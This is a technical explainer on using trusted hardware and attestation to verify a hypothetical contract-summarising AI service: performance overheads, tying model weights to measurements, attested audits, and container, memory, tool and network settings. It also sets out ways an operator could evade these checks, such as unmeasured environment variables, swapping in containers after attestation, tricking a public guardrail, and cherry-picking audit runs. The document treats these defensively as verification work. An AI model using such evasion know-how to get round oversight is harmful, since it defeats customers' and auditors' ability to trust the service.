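| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3 30B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
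| NVIDIA (vendor's own figures) | HGX B300, Qwen3.5 397B | 8,192 in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–3.6% |
| NVIDIA (vendor's own figures) | HGX B300, Qwen3.5 397B | 1,024 in, 1,024 out; 4–256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 in, 2,048 out; 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 in, 256 out; 32 requests at once | 14.4% |
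| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3 8B, unpatched software | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |

Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential-mode figure. The table divides by the ordinary figure, as the other benchmarks do. None of the four groups belongs to NVIDIA, but Zhu's group includes Phala staff, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies presumably benefit from low reported losses.

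Software explains much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid ran each test with confidential mode on and off on the same machine, and found that the slowdown came from communication, while the GPU's arithmetic hardly slowed. Each time the processor launches work on the GPU, it has to send an encrypted command, which raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The vLLM server makes about 185 launches for each step of text generation, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

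An operator can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the launches in advance and sending them as one "graph". In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with everything in one graph. Patches that copy finished tokens in the background removed most of the remaining slowdown on a single GPU. NVIDIA's benchmark used similar changes, so an operator running standard software may not see the same figures.

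A fixed delay also matters less when each step is slow. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, confidential mode added about 0.55 milliseconds per token to the 8B model. The 70B model took about 400 milliseconds per token without confidential mode, so the same delay would add 0.14%. Their finding that large models have almost no overhead may be largely due to that slow configuration.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It occurs mainly while the model reads the input, so it is proportionally smaller when the output is long. The summariser benefits less from this because it reads long documents and writes at most 800 tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured a 3.9% loss with 4,096 tokens in and 1,024 out. In a less tuned configuration on four GPUs, with 256 tokens out, the loss was 9% to 14.5% for inputs of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A well-configured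 summariser might therefore lose from 1% to 15%, depending on the length of its summaries and how the operator divides the model among GPUs.

The wait for the first token can grow more than throughput falls. Wang and colleagues measured increases of 21.8% and 27.8% in this wait. They did not profile the system, so they can't say whether software or hardware caused them. NVIDIA lists the wait among the metrics it collected, but its results table gives only throughput and the time per later token.

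According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests. A customer who wants a fresh nonce for each connection would need a new report each time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the virtual machine.

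## Tying the model weights to the measurement and to test results

The operator claims that the summariser's weights are the file with the published hash. The start-up reports from the processor and the GPU can't confirm this directly, because the weights load later.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs language models in TEEs, describes a way around this. The measured start-up configuration includes the weights' expected digest (hash) and code that checks the weights against it as they load. The launch measurement covers both, so a match shows that the machine will reject any other weights, provided the code works.

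An operator could instead put the weights in the measured image. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the documentation for a network of machines that run AI models, says models are too large for this. Tinfoil prefers one image that can serve many models. On AWS Nitro, an enclave can need memory several times the size of its image, so the prototype in *Attestable Audits* had to load its weights after launch.

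### Checking the weights as they load

The simplest solution is a measured loader, a program that hashes the weights file and stops if the digest is wrong. If the summariser's model had 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights would take up 140 GB, and hashing them at an assumed 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds. The PAL\*M prototype built by Chantasantitam and colleagues was slower. It took about 28 seconds to hash a 15 GB model, and at that rate 140 GB would take over four minutes. Either delay is tolerable for a service that seldom restarts.

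The loader has to hash the same bytes it uses. If it hashes the file on disk and opens the file again to load it, the host can swap the file in between. Tinfoil makes the same objection to tools that check a signature on the weights after download. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents the swap by reading each file into protected memory and hashing it in the same pass. This requires enough protected memory for the whole file. A loader could also hash the weights as it passes them to the GPU, as long as it answers no requests until the final digest matches.

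A hash tree lets a system use part of a file without reading the whole file first. Tinfoil uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks a read-only disk block by block. With the same illustrative 140 GB, it works as follows:

1. A packing tool splits the disk image into blocks of 4 KiB and hashes each one. This gives about 34 million hashes, or about 1.1 GB at 32 bytes each.
2. The tool packs these hashes into new 4 KiB blocks, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn. The number of blocks falls from about 267,000 to 2,087, then 17, then 1. The hash of the last block is the root hash.
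3. The operator puts the 32-byte root hash on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers.
4. When the inference server reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes it and checks the result up the tree to the root, which takes five hashes if none of the tree is already in memory. If any of them is wrong, the server gets a read error instead of the data.

Tinfoil measured a storage overhead of about 0.8%, which agrees with this arithmetic. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer, but once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed. The inference server needs no changes. A related tool, fs-verity, keeps a separate tree for each file, according to kernel documentation hosted by AlmaLinux.

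The protection depends on how the operator sets it up. One dm-verity option makes the kernel check each block only on the first read. The Linux kernel documentation warns that this option detects offline tampering but not online tampering, so a hostile host could supply the correct block once and a different one later. The kernel also can't make the server load its model from the protected disk, so a reviewer has to confirm that the server's launch command points to that disk and that the measurement covers the command. In Tinfoil's *Model weights* example, the file path in that command contains the root hash.

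The root hash also has to reach the verifier in the evidence. COCOON passes it to the inference program as a run-time variable and protects it with a separate hash of the configuration. If the evidence didn't cover that configuration, the host could supply a different model with its own valid root hash.

A root hash covers a whole disk image, so it also depends on the file layout and on the "salt", a value mixed into every hash. Tinfoil's packing tool, *Modelwrap* (2026), derives the salt from the model's name and version, and Tinfoil fixes the layout in numbered specifications. Anyone can therefore download a public model, rebuild the image and compare root hashes. The summariser's weights are private, so its customers can only check whether the root hash stays the same. The audit firm would have to compute the root hash from the actual weights.

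### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

An operator can also encrypt the weights and use a key broker like the one NVIDIA describes, which releases the key only to an attested machine. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the broker runs in a confidential virtual machine. The model's owner gives the broker the key and a release policy, and gives a customer the encrypted weights. The customer's machine decrypts the weights only in protected memory.

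This set-up protects a model's owner from a customer who might copy the weights. The principles in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* are similarly meant to keep users' data, the model, or both confidential. But the set-up does little to stop the summariser's operator from encrypting a cheaper model and having the broker release that model's key instead. Customers still need a digest of the weights to know which ones are running.

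Encryption and digests work well together. Tinfoil's encrypted packages also contain a hash tree, and each package's key depends on the tree's root hash, so a key released for one model doesn't decrypt another.

A launch measurement can also be too coarse to decide which program should get a key. Confidential AI runs many programs on each attested machine, all of which share the same launch measurement. A broker that checked only this measurement could give the summariser's key to any other program on the machine. Confidential AI therefore adds a separate identity for each program.

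### Quantised copies, adapters, tokenizers and sampling settings

Even if the weights have the right digest, other parts of the deployment can change what the model writes.

| Part | What it does | What could change while the weights' digest still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory | The server could round the approved weights to 4 bits while loading them |
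| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights, usually trained for one task | The operator could load an adapter that nobody has reviewed |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model reads, and back | An altered tokenizer could make the model read different words |
| Sampling settings | Control how the program chooses each next token | A higher "temperature" makes unlikely words more common |
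| Context window | Limits how much text the model reads at once | A smaller window could cut off the end of a long contract |

A quantised copy saved as a file has a different digest from the original, and comparing the two digests can't show that the models are related. PAL\*M addresses this by running the quantisation inside a TEE and signing hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the settings and the result. For fine-tuning, it also signs a hash of any adapter used as an input.

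Tinfoil's root hash covers everything in the model's package, including its configuration files, but not options that the operator gives the server at launch. Those need to be on a measured command line or in a measured file.

Small differences in precision may not matter much. *Attestable Audits* compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, counting only answers in a valid format. The 4-bit version scored 56.2% and the 8-bit version 57.5%. The 2-bit version did worse, mostly because more of its answers were invalid. A digest identifies a model but gives no information about its quality, and it changes completely whether one bit differs or the whole model does.

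### The Attestable Audits protocol

Someone has to test the model to learn how good it is. An audit firm could publish a score for the summariser's model, but customers would have to trust that the firm tested the same weights the service runs. *Attestable Audits* proposes a four-party protocol that uses trusted hardware to link the score to those weights.

- The model provider keeps its weights secret.
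- The auditor writes the test code and test data, and shares them only with the regulator.
- The regulator agrees with the auditor on what the test should contain.
- The user wants to know that the model answering them is the one that passed.

They all have to trust the hardware vendor, but not whoever runs the machines. The protocol has an optional preparation step, then an audit, then use by customers.

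1. **Preparation.** A TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The provider checks the evidence and sends the model encrypted with that key. The TEE quantises the model, signs the hashes of both versions, publishes this attestation and returns the smaller version, also encrypted.
2. **Audit.** A new TEE attests to a new key. The provider uses it to send the model, and the auditor uses it to send the test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps both the test code and the model from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes one overall result, R, with an attestation in a transparency log, a public append-only record.
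3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. It hashes the weights that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hash is wrong. The user checks the evidence and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

The model's hash appears in the attestations for both the audit and the answer, so the user can check that the score belongs to the model that answered. The provider can't repeat the audit without the auditor's knowledge in the hope of a luckier score, because the auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new TEE.

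The paper says the audit attestation covers R, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes R separately. The signed data has to include R, because otherwise a dishonest host could publish a false score next to a genuine signature.

The protocol also lets a provider audit the quantised model and deploy the full model under that score, on the assumption that one approximates the other. The operator of the summariser could avoid this assumption by deploying the version that the auditor tested.

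The prototype runs a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. The model receives 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (toxic prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards). The paper compares the enclave with three ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
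|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

By the paper's figures, inference in the enclave costs about 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU ($5.80 against $2.61) and about 48 times as much as on a GPU ($0.12). The paper's introduction presents the GPU ratio as 21.7, but that number compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The enclave and GPU costs are not quite like-for-like, because the GPU ran the model at 16 bits.

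The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. The rest of the factor of 2.2 comes from having to rent a machine twice as large. Most of the expense therefore comes from running a language model without a GPU. *Attestable Audits* suggests that confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and it could be much lower still, judging by the H100 and B200 benchmarks above.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

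Laminator and PAL\*M attest individual steps, such as training a model, testing it or using it to answer one question. A verifier can then link these steps through the hashes they share.

Laminator runs a short Python script, the "measurer", in an Intel SGX enclave. To attest accuracy, the script loads a model and a test dataset, computes the share of correct answers, and has the hardware sign the score along with hashes of the model and dataset. The enclave's measurement covers the script. The verifier has a list of approved scripts and what each may be used to attest, so a script approved for accuracy can't be used to attest claims about training data. Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator only on small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters.

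PAL\*M applies this approach to language models. It puts the name of the operation, a challenge value and the hashes of the inputs and outputs into the caller-supplied field of the TDX report, and adds the GPU's evidence.

Large datasets were an obstacle because they may not fit in protected memory. Programs therefore read them from the host's disk, often in random order, and an ordinary hash would change with the order. PAL\*M instead combines each record *dᵢ* with its position *i*, turns the pair into a large number with a function *h*, and multiplies the results modulo a 2048-bit prime *q*:

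M = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n) mod q

The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, but it changes if the host returns the wrong record for a position. This check works only when the program reads every record exactly once.

Laminator reports overhead as the extra time relative to the original running time, while PAL\*M reports it as a share of the new, longer total.

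| Operation | Laminator | PAL\*M, data in memory | PAL\*M, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | 0.36–2.05% | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Training | Up to 0.32% | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Testing | Up to 0.35% | 0.1–2.5% | 0.2–11.2% |
| One answer | 39–3,955% | 46–66% | Not applicable |
| Session of 50 questions | Not tested | 3.8–11.4% | Not applicable |

The highest figures for testing and for sessions are slightly above the 11% limit that PAL\*M's abstract gives for common operations. The 66% for one answer understates the slowdown, because the time for Llama 3.1 8B nearly tripled, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Most of the increase came from hashing the whole model again.

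Laminator's 3,955% overhead comes from a tiny model that needed less than a millisecond per answer, while the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign. Duddu and colleagues also tried attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer in software, which had an overhead of 17% to 117%. (Their table lists 0.17 to 1.17 under a percentage heading, but the underlying times show that these are fractions.) Much of this overhead again came from hashing the model.

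The summariser could avoid most of this overhead because its weights never change. It could check them once at start-up, attest to a signing key, and then sign only the hashes of each document and summary.

Both systems leave more of the testing to the provider than *Attestable Audits* does. A provider that runs its own tests could repeat them and publish only the best result. To prevent providers from selecting single answers in the same way, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish challenge values that expire, or ask for evidence of a whole session. An auditor could use expiring challenges for tests too, though a fast provider might still run a test several times before the challenge expires.

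### From a passed test to a safe service

Suppose the audit firm has published an attested score, and a customer's software confirms that the summariser runs the same weights. To conclude that the service is safe, the customer also has to assume that the service uses the model the way the test did, and that the test covers what the service will do.

The prototype's own summary test shows how easily both assumptions can fail. Its prompts specified summaries of at most 150 characters, the temperature was a low 0.1, and any prompt longer than the 8,192-token context window was skipped. The summariser writes up to 800 tokens and reads contracts, some of which would be too long for that window. Even with identical weights, a good score on short news articles would be weak evidence that the model summarises long contracts well.

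The auditor can fix the mismatch in settings by testing the complete deployment, including its instructions, tokenizer, sampling settings and inference code, and signing hashes of all its parts. Customers could then compare these hashes with the evidence from the running service. Finding a test that covers how the service is used is harder, because customers will send in documents that the test didn't include.

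Chance also affects the score. The prototype's 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU across the three processor set-ups, and the paper attributes the smaller differences between set-ups to random sampling. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. In the enclave, 12 of the 500 responses to ToxicChat (2.4%) were toxic. Even if none had been, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6%. A service that handles 10,000 similar prompts a day would then produce up to 60 toxic responses daily. This estimate assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users send, but an attacker can look for documents that cause failures.

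Providers can also prepare for a test they know. *Attestable Audits* keeps the auditor's data secret partly to prevent this, but its prototype used public benchmarks that a provider could have trained on. New, unpublished test documents would make the score more credible.

A high score also doesn't show whether the rest of the service keeps a copy of each contract, so the settings for memory, tools and network access need separate evidence.

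## Putting memory, tool and network settings under measurement

A setting is attested only if changing it changes the measurement, or if measured code refuses every other value. An auditor can test one of the summariser's settings by changing it and restarting the service. The evidence should then stop matching the reference values, or the service should refuse to run. If the service runs normally and the evidence still matches, a customer can't learn anything about that setting from the evidence.

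Meta broke this rule in Private Processing, the system that runs WhatsApp's AI features in TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, after the hardware took its measurement. A malicious insider could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load an extra library into a program, and so run their own code on a machine whose evidence still matched.

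A year earlier, Meta had set itself much the same rule in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), which requires that any attempt to change the confidentiality guarantee make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". The unmeasured variables allowed a change that caused neither. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, before launch Meta fixed most of the critical flaws found by this audit and a second one.

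Settings can also go unmeasured when they come in through mounts, which make storage from elsewhere appear in a program's file system, or through the control interface the host uses to manage a running machine.

### How container settings enter the evidence

Operators often package a service as containers, each of which holds a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, starts them in groups called pods. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own confidential virtual machine. The host still manages the pod by sending requests to an agent inside the virtual machine, which then starts containers, mounts storage or runs commands.

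The launch measurement covers the agent but not the containers, which are loaded later. Confidential Containers warns that, by default, two workloads with different container images can produce interchangeable attestation reports.

*Confidential Container Groups* describes an attack that uses this gap. The host starts the expected containers, waits until an outside party has checked the report and sent its secrets, and then loads a container that opens the machine to attack. A fresher report would not help, because the host acts after the outside party has read it. The article presents Parma, Microsoft's design for confidential containers on Azure Container Instances. To address this attack, Parma measures a policy at launch, and the policy lists everything the agent may do later.

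Three mechanisms put container settings into the evidence:

| Mechanism | What the hash covers | Where the verifier finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Init-Data (Confidential Containers) | The agent's policy, and settings for attestation, keys and image downloads | HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP, MRCONFIGID on TDX, or PCR 8 of a virtual TPM |
| Execution policy (Azure Container Instances) | Permitted image layers, commands, environment variables, mounts and later actions | HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP |
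| Container definition (dstack) | A file that names the images and their settings | RTMR3 on TDX |

**Init-Data** is a text document that the operator supplies with the pod. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* gives the procedure for TDX and SEV-SNP:

1. The host starts the virtual machine and writes the document's hash into a field of the hardware's report. The field is fixed from then on.
2. Software inside the machine hashes the document it received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the pod does not start.
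3. The verifier compares the field with its reference value.

A dishonest host could supply a different document along with that document's correct hash. The pod would start, but a verifier that checks the Init-Data hash would find the wrong value. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software for Kubernetes, explains that this hash has a separate field from the launch measurement, which covers the kernel, its first files and its command line. A verifier that checks only the launch measurement will accept any policy.

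The policy needs careful reading. The project's documentation includes a sample policy, labeled restrictive, that allows only one container image, identified by its digest. As printed, its rule for starting a container checks only that the image is among the container's storage sources. It doesn't check the start command, the environment variables or the other mounts, so the host could still use LD_PRELOAD. The genpolicy tool writes a fuller policy from the pod's description, and the documentation tells operators to review the result before using it.

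Some values aren't known in advance. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developers' conference, propose a policy that fixes the image digest but accepts any environment variable whose name fits a pattern such as SERVICE_*. Those variables are not attested, so a reviewer has to confirm that none of them affects the service's limits.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), whose group has a competing product, claim in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* that Confidential Containers attests only the guest operating system and leaves the containers unverified. This holds for the default set-up, but not for one with a suitable policy in Init-Data. In CORDE, Shiina and colleagues used Init-Data to bind image digests, start commands and mounts to the attestation evidence.

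**Azure's execution policy** works in a similar way. The agent checks the policy before mounting a device, starting a container, running a command, sending a signal to a program or releasing logs. *Confidential Container Groups* compares the security argument to a proof by induction, because the hardware attests the starting state and the policy permits only acceptable steps from each state to the next. In a test with an inference server, running inside SEV-SNP reduced throughput from 16.42 to 12.62 inferences per second, and adding the policy reduced it only slightly further, to 12.58.

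The article also states that Parma can't protect users from a bad container that the policy allows. This matters for the summariser because its operator writes the policy. The hash proves that the operator is following the policy, but someone still has to judge whether the policy is good.

Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* describes a related policy that lists each container's image, commands, mounts and environment variables. The policy also covers whether the main file system is read-only and whether a process may gain new privileges.

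**dstack** is open-source software that Phala uses to run containers in TDX machines. It hashes the container definition, a file called app-compose.json, with SHA-256, according to Phala's *Verify your application*. zkSecurity's security audit, *Phala dstack*, explains that the machine records this hash in RTMR3 before it receives any keys for storage or encrypted connections. A verifier can fetch the file, hash it and compare the result with the recorded one.

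A matching hash doesn't make the settings safe. One of dstack's own example files starts a Jupyter notebook, a program for running whatever code a user types into a browser. The container runs as administrator in privileged mode, shares the machine's network and mounts the machine's whole file system. Attestation covers all of these settings, even though they place almost no limits on what the code can do.

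The example also names its image without a digest, so the hash covers only the name, and the image behind that name can change without changing the hash. Environment variables can have the same gap, because dstack lets an operator supply encrypted values at deployment and only refer to them in the definition. But Phala lists environment variables among the things linked to its report, so an auditor should change one and see whether the evidence changes.

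### No memory between requests

The summariser's operator claims to keep nothing derived from a document after returning the summary. The relevant settings are those for storage, keys, caches and logs.

Encrypted storage can still retain data. On Phala's service, data that a container writes to disk stays there through restarts and upgrades, encrypted so that the host can't read it. CORDE's inference containers have read-only main file systems and keep temporary files in memory. A policy can require both the read-only file system and the in-memory temporary files. A file in memory still lasts until a program deletes it or the machine stops, so the summariser's code has to delete its temporary files after each request.

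Encrypted data stays readable after the machine that wrote it shuts down only if the key is still available. CORDE saves encrypted conversations, and a new instance can read them because it can get the same key from another service. The summariser's configuration should therefore not include a request for a storage key. Parma encrypts its temporary disk space with a key that it creates at start-up and never stores elsewhere, so the data is unreadable after shutdown. The machine can still read the data while it is running, which for a summariser might be weeks.

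The summariser needs a stricter cache setting than CORDE's, which separates the cache by user. Two contracts from the same customer would still share a cache under that setting, which the summariser's claim rules out. The operator could use the server's measured command line to turn off cache reuse between requests. The code would also have to clear old entries, because they may remain in memory even when no request can reuse them.

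A contract can leave the machine in logs even if the service never writes it to disk. The *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, leaves users to decide where their workloads write logs. Parma's policy has separate rules for logs from the machine, logs from the containers and "stack dumps", which can expose a program's working data. In dstack, a reviewer can look for the `public_logs` field in the definition. This field appears in Shade Agent Framework's *shade-attestation 0.2.0*, a code library for checking dstack evidence. If the field is switched on, the reviewer should find out what the program logs.

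A debug shell would defeat all of these precautions, because the operator could use it to read documents while the model processes them. A policy allows such a shell if it permits `ExecProcessRequest`, the request to run a command in a container. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, part of the guide to its version of Confidential Containers, tells operators to disable this request at a minimum and not to use the permissive default policy in production. On Microsoft's Kubernetes service, an operator who wants a shell or log output has to change the policy and redeploy, according to Microsoft's *Confidential Containers (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*. The changed policy has a different hash, which customers' software can detect.

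An unmeasured mount is harder to spot. According to the release notes for an early version of Confidential Containers, the agent did not check mount requests, so a malicious host might have been able to attach a shared file system. A program could then have written temporary files to the host instead of to private storage. The sign of an unmeasured mount is either a policy with no list of permitted mounts or a running container with a mount that isn't on the list.

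### No tools

The operator claims that the program never passes the model's output to another program as a command. The container image should therefore contain no code that does this, and the model's output should have no route to a tool elsewhere. (A service that needs tools has to attest which ones it has.)

Container policies restrict which requests the host can make to the agent, so they can prevent the operator from adding a container later, but they don't stop a program inside an approved container from starting another program. An inference server could run the model's output as a shell command without sending the agent a request. Removing shells and other unneeded programs from the image reduces the danger, but many inference servers are written in Python and need an interpreter that can run arbitrary code. A reviewer has to trace the model's output through the server's code to check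 whether it can be executed.

An operator could also add a second container to the pod to read the model's output and act on it. This would appear as an extra entry in the policy's list of containers. Two other signs that the model may have tools are a server command-line option that turns on tool calling and a mounted directory from which the server loads plug-ins. The directory is more worrying if the measurement covers its location but not its contents, because the operator could then add a tool without changing the evidence.

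### No outbound network access

A TEE does not itself restrict network traffic, so a program that forwarded every contract to the operator could still produce valid evidence. NVIDIA places network connections and storage security outside the trust boundary of Confidential Containers and leaves both to the application.

The container policies don't fill this gap either. Parma's list of controlled actions covers devices, containers, commands and logs, but not opening a network connection.

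The summariser therefore needs a network rule in measured software. A firewall in the virtual machine's kernel could block every connection the machine tries to open, including DNS lookups, which can also carry data. The measurement must cover the firewall's rules, and the container must not have permission to change them. A cloud provider's firewall could block the same traffic, but the operator could switch it off without changing the machine's measurement.

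A rule that blocks all network traffic from the start may prevent the service from starting, because the machine may have to download its container images and contact a key broker. Init-Data includes the addresses for this. If the machine does make these connections, the operator's claim that it "opens no network connections of its own" is false as worded. An accurate claim would be that it opens none after accepting its first document. Measured code could enforce this by closing the outbound routes before it accepts any requests.

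Even a perfect outbound rule must still allow replies to customers. The operator could connect as an ordinary customer and send a secret phrase that makes the program return someone else's contract. The firewall could not distinguish this from a normal reply. The attack works only if the program has kept the contract and is written to respond to the phrase, so the network claim depends on the memory claim and on code review.

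NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025) covers a service much like the illustrative one. Users send a batch of messages, and a language model in a TEE returns a summary. According to heise online, NCC Group found that the protected machines had network interfaces the service didn't need, which a compromised host could have used to extract data.

A reviewer can look for such interfaces in the machine's list of virtual devices. On dstack, adding one might also change RTMR0, the register for virtual hardware. Other signs are a container that shares the machine's network, as in the Jupyter example, and a firewall that appears only in the cloud provider's settings.

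### Maximum output length

The 800-token limit is the easiest of these claims to attest, since a few lines of measured code can enforce it. Customers can still ask for a shorter summary, as long as the code rejects any request for a longer one.

The usual mistake would be to measure a default instead of a limit. Model servers commonly let each request set its own maximum length, so 800 tokens might apply only when the request doesn't set one. Anyone can test for this by sending a request about a long document with the maximum set to 2,000 tokens. A reply longer than 800 tokens disproves the claimed limit, but a shorter one proves little, since the model may have had no more to write.

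The limit could also come from an environment variable whose value the evidence doesn't cover, in which case a reviewer would see the variable's name in the start command instead of the number 800. Some servers can return several alternative answers to one request, so the operator should state whether the limit applies to each answer or to the whole reply.

### Checks run by the operator's own process

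An operator could check the settings without trusted hardware by having its own software compare them with approved values. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested such a check in a simulation of eight organisations whose AI agents work together. Before an agent runs, ATI compares its model, one of its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions.

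In the test, nothing stopped an attacker from replacing the model when ATI was absent, and the other safeguards that the researchers added first made no difference. With the comparison switched on, ATI stopped every replacement. It also stopped every attempt to alter the agent's instructions. Without ATI, only 27% of those attempts failed, because the model itself refused them.

These results assume that the attacker can change the agent but not the program that checks it. Nguyen and Husain explain that the checks are "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". They consider a signature unnecessary in the simulation because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. With the summariser, the operator is such a party and could edit the comparison to pass every time, so a pass would prove nothing to a customer.

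The comparison also checks less than a measurement of the software would. ATI identifies the tool by its module and function names, so different code under the same names might pass. The model and tool checks together took 0.2 microseconds, which is far too short to hash a file of weights, so they must rely on a name or some other stored value.

Nguyen and Husain have also released ATI as a software package, which they did not use for the attack tests. In this version, the organisation that receives a request can demand a signed report of the calling agent's model, tools and instructions. But the caller's own host produces the report, and the researchers acknowledge that ATI can't detect a false one from a compromised host. They suggest using a TPM or TEE to fix this, but have not built one into the prototype.

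## Attesting agents that use tools or private instructions

The summarising service is easy to attest because its operator can fix and measure everything that shapes a summary. Suppose the operator turns it into an agent, a system in which the model plans several steps and calls outside programs (tools). The agent searches the web for the laws a contract cites, and the operator wants to hide the agent's instructions from competitors. The search engine runs on someone else's computers, so measurements of the operator's machine don't cover it. The operator also can't publish the instructions for customers to check without revealing them to competitors.

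*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of confidential computing for agents. It classes external tools, storage and document search as wholly or partly outside the attested boundary, and finds no established framework that protects an agent from end to end. It also points out that text an agent reads can change what the agent does next, whereas programmers fix the logic of ordinary cloud software in advance.

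### A public wrapper around a private agent

An operator could include a hash of its secret instructions in the evidence. Customers would then know that the instructions stay the same, but not what they contain. The operator could also attest a public program that controls the private part. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* does this with a guardrail, a program that checks a model's inputs, tool calls or answers against safety rules. It addresses the risk that a developer advertises a guardrail and then skips or weakens it.

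1. A TEE starts from a public image that contains the guardrail and a wrapper program, and the hardware measures the image.
2. The developer loads the private agent, including its instructions. This does not change the measurement.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
4. For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the answer.
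5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and recomputes the hash.

The developer can change the private agent without repeating a full test of the kind that *Attestable Audits* requires.

The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave on an m5.xlarge machine, with GPT-5.1 as the model. In simulated attacks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed evidence 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should with sound hashes and signatures. These tests didn't include attempts to trick the guardrail.

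The enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering prompts from ToxicChat | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but all four rows average about 30%. Signing the evidence takes another 98 ms, and the user's check takes 5 ms. The machine costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent ($0.0104). Most of the difference is due to memory, because the enclave needs a machine large enough to hold its entire software image in memory.

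The enclave called GPT-5.1 through an external API, so the evidence does not cover the model's weights. It also does not cover the weights of the safety guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3, which ran behind OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to model hosts. The evidence can show that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not that Llama Guard's weights produced it. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but users still have to decide whether they trust that service.

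### Why the proof does not make the agent safe

Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, which gives a combined (F1) score of 0.56. An attested answer can therefore be an unsafe one that the guardrail missed.

The guardrail's source code also has to be public, so a malicious developer can search in private for ways around it. In the paper's example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof even though its developer has tricked the guardrail into passing false advice. The private agent might also attack the wrapper from inside, since an agent that can run commands in the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The paper suggests limiting the private part to text prompts, which the machine cannot execute.

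With that restriction, the method works quite well for some of the summariser's limits. A public wrapper could refuse every tool call and stop each summary at 800 tokens, and both limits would hold regardless of the secret instructions. A guardrail that classifies advice as harmful or harmless offers much less assurance, because the operator can adjust the secret instructions until harmful answers pass.

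Users also need to know what the hardware signed. In a version for Telegram, the signed data contain the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "no" to one question as the answer to another.

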